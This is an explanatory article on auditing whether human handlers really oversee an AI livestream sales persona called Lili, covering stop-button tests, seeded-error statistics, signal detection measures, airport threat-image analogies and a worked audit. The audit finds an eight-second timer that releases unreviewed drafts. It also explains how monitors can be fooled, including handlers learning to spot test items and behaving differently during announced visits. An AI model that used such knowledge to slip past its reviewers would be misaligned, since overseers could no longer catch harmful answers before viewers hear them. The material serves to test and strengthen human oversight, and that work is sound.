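In the stop test, the handler presses the button on the auditor's signal while a recorder runs on the public stream. The time from the press to the last audible word is the part of the delay caused by the machine. At two and a half words a second, a 0.7-second delay lets through about two words. The auditor should then wait to see who can restart Lili. If a manager or the software restarts her ten seconds later without asking the handler, the handler has only paused her.

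### What did Lili just say?

An auditor can quickly test the handler's attention by blanking their screen and asking about the past minute. Questions about events, such as "Did Lili promise anybody a refund?", are better than questions about exact wording, which an attentive person might forget. If each question has four possible answers, someone guessing has only a 2 per cent chance of getting six or more out of ten right.

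A handler can beat that mark and still miss errors, and a good approver may forget each answer as soon as she has judged it. Failing is more informative than passing, because a handler who doesn't know that Lili has spent the past minute on allergies wasn't following the stream.

The auditor can also replay a recorded stream with the same questions and model but without the handler's inputs, and see which outputs change. Lili, a persona with a motion-capture performer, will stand still and silent in the replay if the performer controls her. If she keeps selling, software was driving her instead.

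Replaying an approved stream takes more care. Once the replay gives a different answer, the viewers' later questions no longer fit, so the auditor should compare one answer at a time and return to the real conversation after each. Models also vary from run to run. If two replays without the handler differ from each other in 12 answers, then finding 15 differences between a replay and the real stream is only weak evidence that the handler had an effect. The auditor can avoid both problems by comparing the real stream with the drafts the model wrote at the time, provided the operator kept them in a signed log.

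Replay has the same weakness as the override rate because it shows only what the handler changed, not what she would have changed. An auditor can use it to disprove a claim that a human drives the persona, but not to show that an approver who changed nothing was idle.

### Fifty-nine errors and none missed

If a handler misses 5 per cent of harmful drafts, her chance of catching 59 seeded errors in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. So if she catches all 59, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that her miss rate is below 5 per cent. Fewer than 59 would not be enough, because the chance of catching 58 in a row is 5.1 per cent.

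If she misses three of the 59 seeded errors, her observed miss rate is 5.1 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be as high as 12.6 per cent. The auditor would need to seed 153 errors to conclude, despite three misses, that her true rate is below 5 per cent.

| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed | Chance that a handler who really misses 2% will pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
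| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% |

The last column is a good reason to run the larger test. A handler who misses one harmful draft in 50 is well within the limit, yet she would fail the 59-error test seven times out of ten. The auditor must choose the row in advance, because adding errors after each miss until the handler passes would give her several chances, and the confidence would no longer be 95 per cent.

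These calculations assume that the seeded errors resemble the real ones. Fifty-nine versions of the pregnancy claim test only one kind of mistake. Seeding obvious errors also overstates how many real ones the handler would catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29 per cent of the errors that were off by two points and 55 per cent of those off by four. The best source of seeded errors is the model's own past mistakes.

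How often seeded errors appear also affects the result, because people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare (the prevalence effect). A handler who sees 15 seeded errors a shift will probably be better at catching errors than one who sees a single real error. The operator should keep planting errors at the same rate after the auditor leaves, or the test result will soon overstate how well the handler catches them.

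### Separating misses from false alarms

A handler could catch every seeded error by rejecting everything. The auditor therefore has to count false alarms as well, meaning good drafts that she rejects. Signal detection theory combines the two counts into separate measures of how well she tells good drafts from bad ones and how readily she rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work:

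sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. Rates of 0 or 100 per cent would give infinite values, so the auditor adds half to each count and one to each total. A handler who rejects at random has a d′ of about zero. A high c means she wants a lot of evidence before rejecting anything, and a negative c means she rejects on slight suspicion.

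Suppose three handlers each see 59 seeded errors and 600 good drafts.

| Handler | Seeded errors rejected | Good drafts rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 56 | 12 | 3.6 | 0.23 |
| Suspicious | 56 | 180 | 2.1 | −0.52 |
| Reluctant | 30 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.39 |

The careful and suspicious handlers both missed three errors, but the suspicious one also silenced Lili 180 times for no reason. The reluctant handler missed 29, yet she tells good from bad better than the suspicious one does. She needs permission to reject when she has doubts, and more training in skin care would do little for her. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy and agreement rates can hide a shift in how much evidence people demand.

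The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They also often disagreed with a wrong rating without changing their own, so the auditor should count a handler's actions rather than what she says she noticed.

How readily should a handler reject? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold. If one counts only the costs of mistakes, it reduces to:

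threshold = (good drafts per bad draft) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The handler should reject a draft when the ratio of two likelihoods, that a bad draft would produce what she sees and that a good one would, reaches a threshold. The threshold is the number of good drafts per bad one, divided by how many times more harm a miss does than a needless silence. With 499 good drafts to each bad one and a miss that does 1,000 times as much harm, it is about 0.5, so she should reject even when what she sees is up to twice as likely to come from a good draft. The reluctant handler's threshold, e^(d′ × c), is about 51. For a joke, where a miss may be only twice as harmful as a silence, the best threshold is about 250, so even she rejects too readily.

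### Fake bombs at the airport

Airports have used seeded errors to test screeners on a large scale for years. A threat image projection system adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system shows whether the threat was fake, and if it was, she must examine the bag again without it. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they resume work if their score falls below a minimum.

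In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system put fake threats in 2.9 per cent of bags. At that rate, about 16 of Lili's 540 answers a shift would be tests. The scores also predicted how well screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. The odds that a screener caught them rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in her score.

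Screeners nevertheless found only 79 per cent of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the fake images. If Lili's handler catches 95 per cent of seeded errors, an auditor should likewise expect a lower rate for real ones. To run a similar covert test, the auditor can pose as a viewer and ask a question that the model is known to get wrong. The public will hear the wrong answer if the handler misses it, so this test is acceptable only for harmless mistakes, such as the size of the jar.

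Ranking individual handlers takes more tests than checking whether a team meets a limit. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 tests per screener before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They needed an average of 214 to reach 80 per cent, the level advisable when a score affects someone's job. Two misses in 20 tests are therefore too little evidence for an operator to discipline a handler.

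Workload and time on shift also affect the test result. CASRA, a Swiss research centre, describes a study of threat-image data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high (CASRA, 2018). An auditor who plants every error in the first ten minutes of a shift is therefore likely to overestimate how well the human detects errors over the whole shift.

One weakness of these tests is that some people learn to recognise them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 fake-threat images. The screeners judged 34 per cent unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay where no terrorist would leave it.

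The damage seems to be small, though. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment with 83 screeners. It estimates that the miss rate would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent without badly aligned threats. Screeners' familiarity with the test images may do more harm. The average score at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, and they couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned the pictures.

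Handlers can also recognize seeded errors in text, for example when a draft mentions a viewer whose name never appears in the chat, or when errors arrive every 20 minutes. The auditor should vary the timing, use each false draft only once and have Lili's own model write the drafts. It is also worth mixing 50 seeded errors with 50 real ones and asking former handlers to sort them. If they get about half right, they can't tell the difference.

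### Announced visits and friendly auditors

Handlers will read drafts more carefully when they know an auditor is in the building. Seeded errors partly solve this, because software can keep planting them for weeks. The operator should tell handlers that tests happen, as airports do, but not when. The auditor can also compare handlers' behavior during the visit with logs from before anyone knew about it. If the median time to accept a draft was 1.8 seconds last month and is 6.4 seconds this week, the test results apply only to this week.

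An operator that chooses and pays its auditor is harder to deal with, because it can replace an auditor who fails it. TRUSTe's privacy certificates showed that a paid certifier may check very little. *Agent Reliability Profiles* calls for qualified independent assessors and rules on conflicts of interest. For results that companies can compare, it also calls for a hidden set of test scenarios that changes regularly. These measures help little if the operator decides which persona and shift the auditor sees, so the auditor should pick both at random from the roster.

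The companies that take the tests at British airports do not manage them. According to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a QinetiQ paper, QinetiQ manages the set of fake threats for cabin baggage and reviews the resulting images for the aviation regulator and the transport department. A livestreaming platform could similarly keep a bank of false drafts, plant them on operators' consoles and collect the results itself. It could also assign auditors and collect their fees. This would be much cheaper for a small seller than a private audit, but the platform also earns money from the streams and may not want many of them to fail.

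### A worked audit of Lili

Lili's operator tells a platform that a trained handler reads every answer before Lili speaks it and stops at least 95 per cent of those that could harm a viewer. The platform assigns an auditor, who sets the pass marks below and then tests three handlers over ten shifts and about 5,500 answers. The handlers know only that tests will happen sometime in the quarter.

| Check | Pass mark | Result |
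|---|---|---|
| Authority | Handlers can reject any draft without penalty | Pass: one click, no effect on pay |
| Previous month's log | A handler's decision on every answer | **Fail: a timer released 220 of 11,000** |
| Seeded errors | At most 3 of 153 missed | Pass: 3 missed |
| False alarms | Under 5% of good drafts rejected | Pass: 2% |
| Stop | Silence within 1 second, 20 times out of 20 | Pass: slowest 0.7 seconds |
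| Takeover | Correct answer within 20 seconds, 10 times out of 10 | Pass: slowest 17 seconds |
| Questions about the past minute | Each handler gets at least 6 of 10 right | Pass: 7, 8 and 9 |
| Replay of one shift from saved drafts | Removing the handler changes some answers for the worse | Pass: 15 answers change and one becomes harmful |

The handlers took a median of six seconds to accept a draft both before and during the audit, so the audit doesn't seem to have made them more careful.

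The failure comes from the timer, which releases any draft after eight seconds. Of the 220 answers it released, 185 went out in the ten minutes after Lili announced a discount. During those minutes, she gave a short answer every ten seconds instead of every 40, and the handler couldn't keep up.

Handlers missed only three of the 153 seeded errors overall, but the same pattern appears when the auditor separates the discount periods from the rest. At ordinary times they missed one of 136, which puts the true miss rate below 3.5 per cent. During the discounts they missed two of 17, both because the timer ran out, and the true rate could be as high as a third.

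The auditor concludes that the operator's claim is false because a single failure is enough to reject it, even with seven passes. *Agent Reliability Profiles* uses a similar rule, in which the lowest of an agent's four ratings sets its overall level of assurance. The handlers control Lili for most of the shift, but for about ten minutes, when the most people are buying, she says some things that no human decided she should say.

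The operator can fix this by having Lili say "let me check that" when the eight seconds run out, or by slowing her down during discounts. The auditor would then retest the handlers with 59 new errors, and they would have to catch every one to pass. The retest would use a private stream that reproduces the rush, because real discounts would take months to supply that many errors. The report also lists the changes that would cancel a pass, including a new model, a redesigned console or a second persona for each handler. Until the retest, the operator must switch the timer off if it wants to claim that a handler approves Lili's answers.
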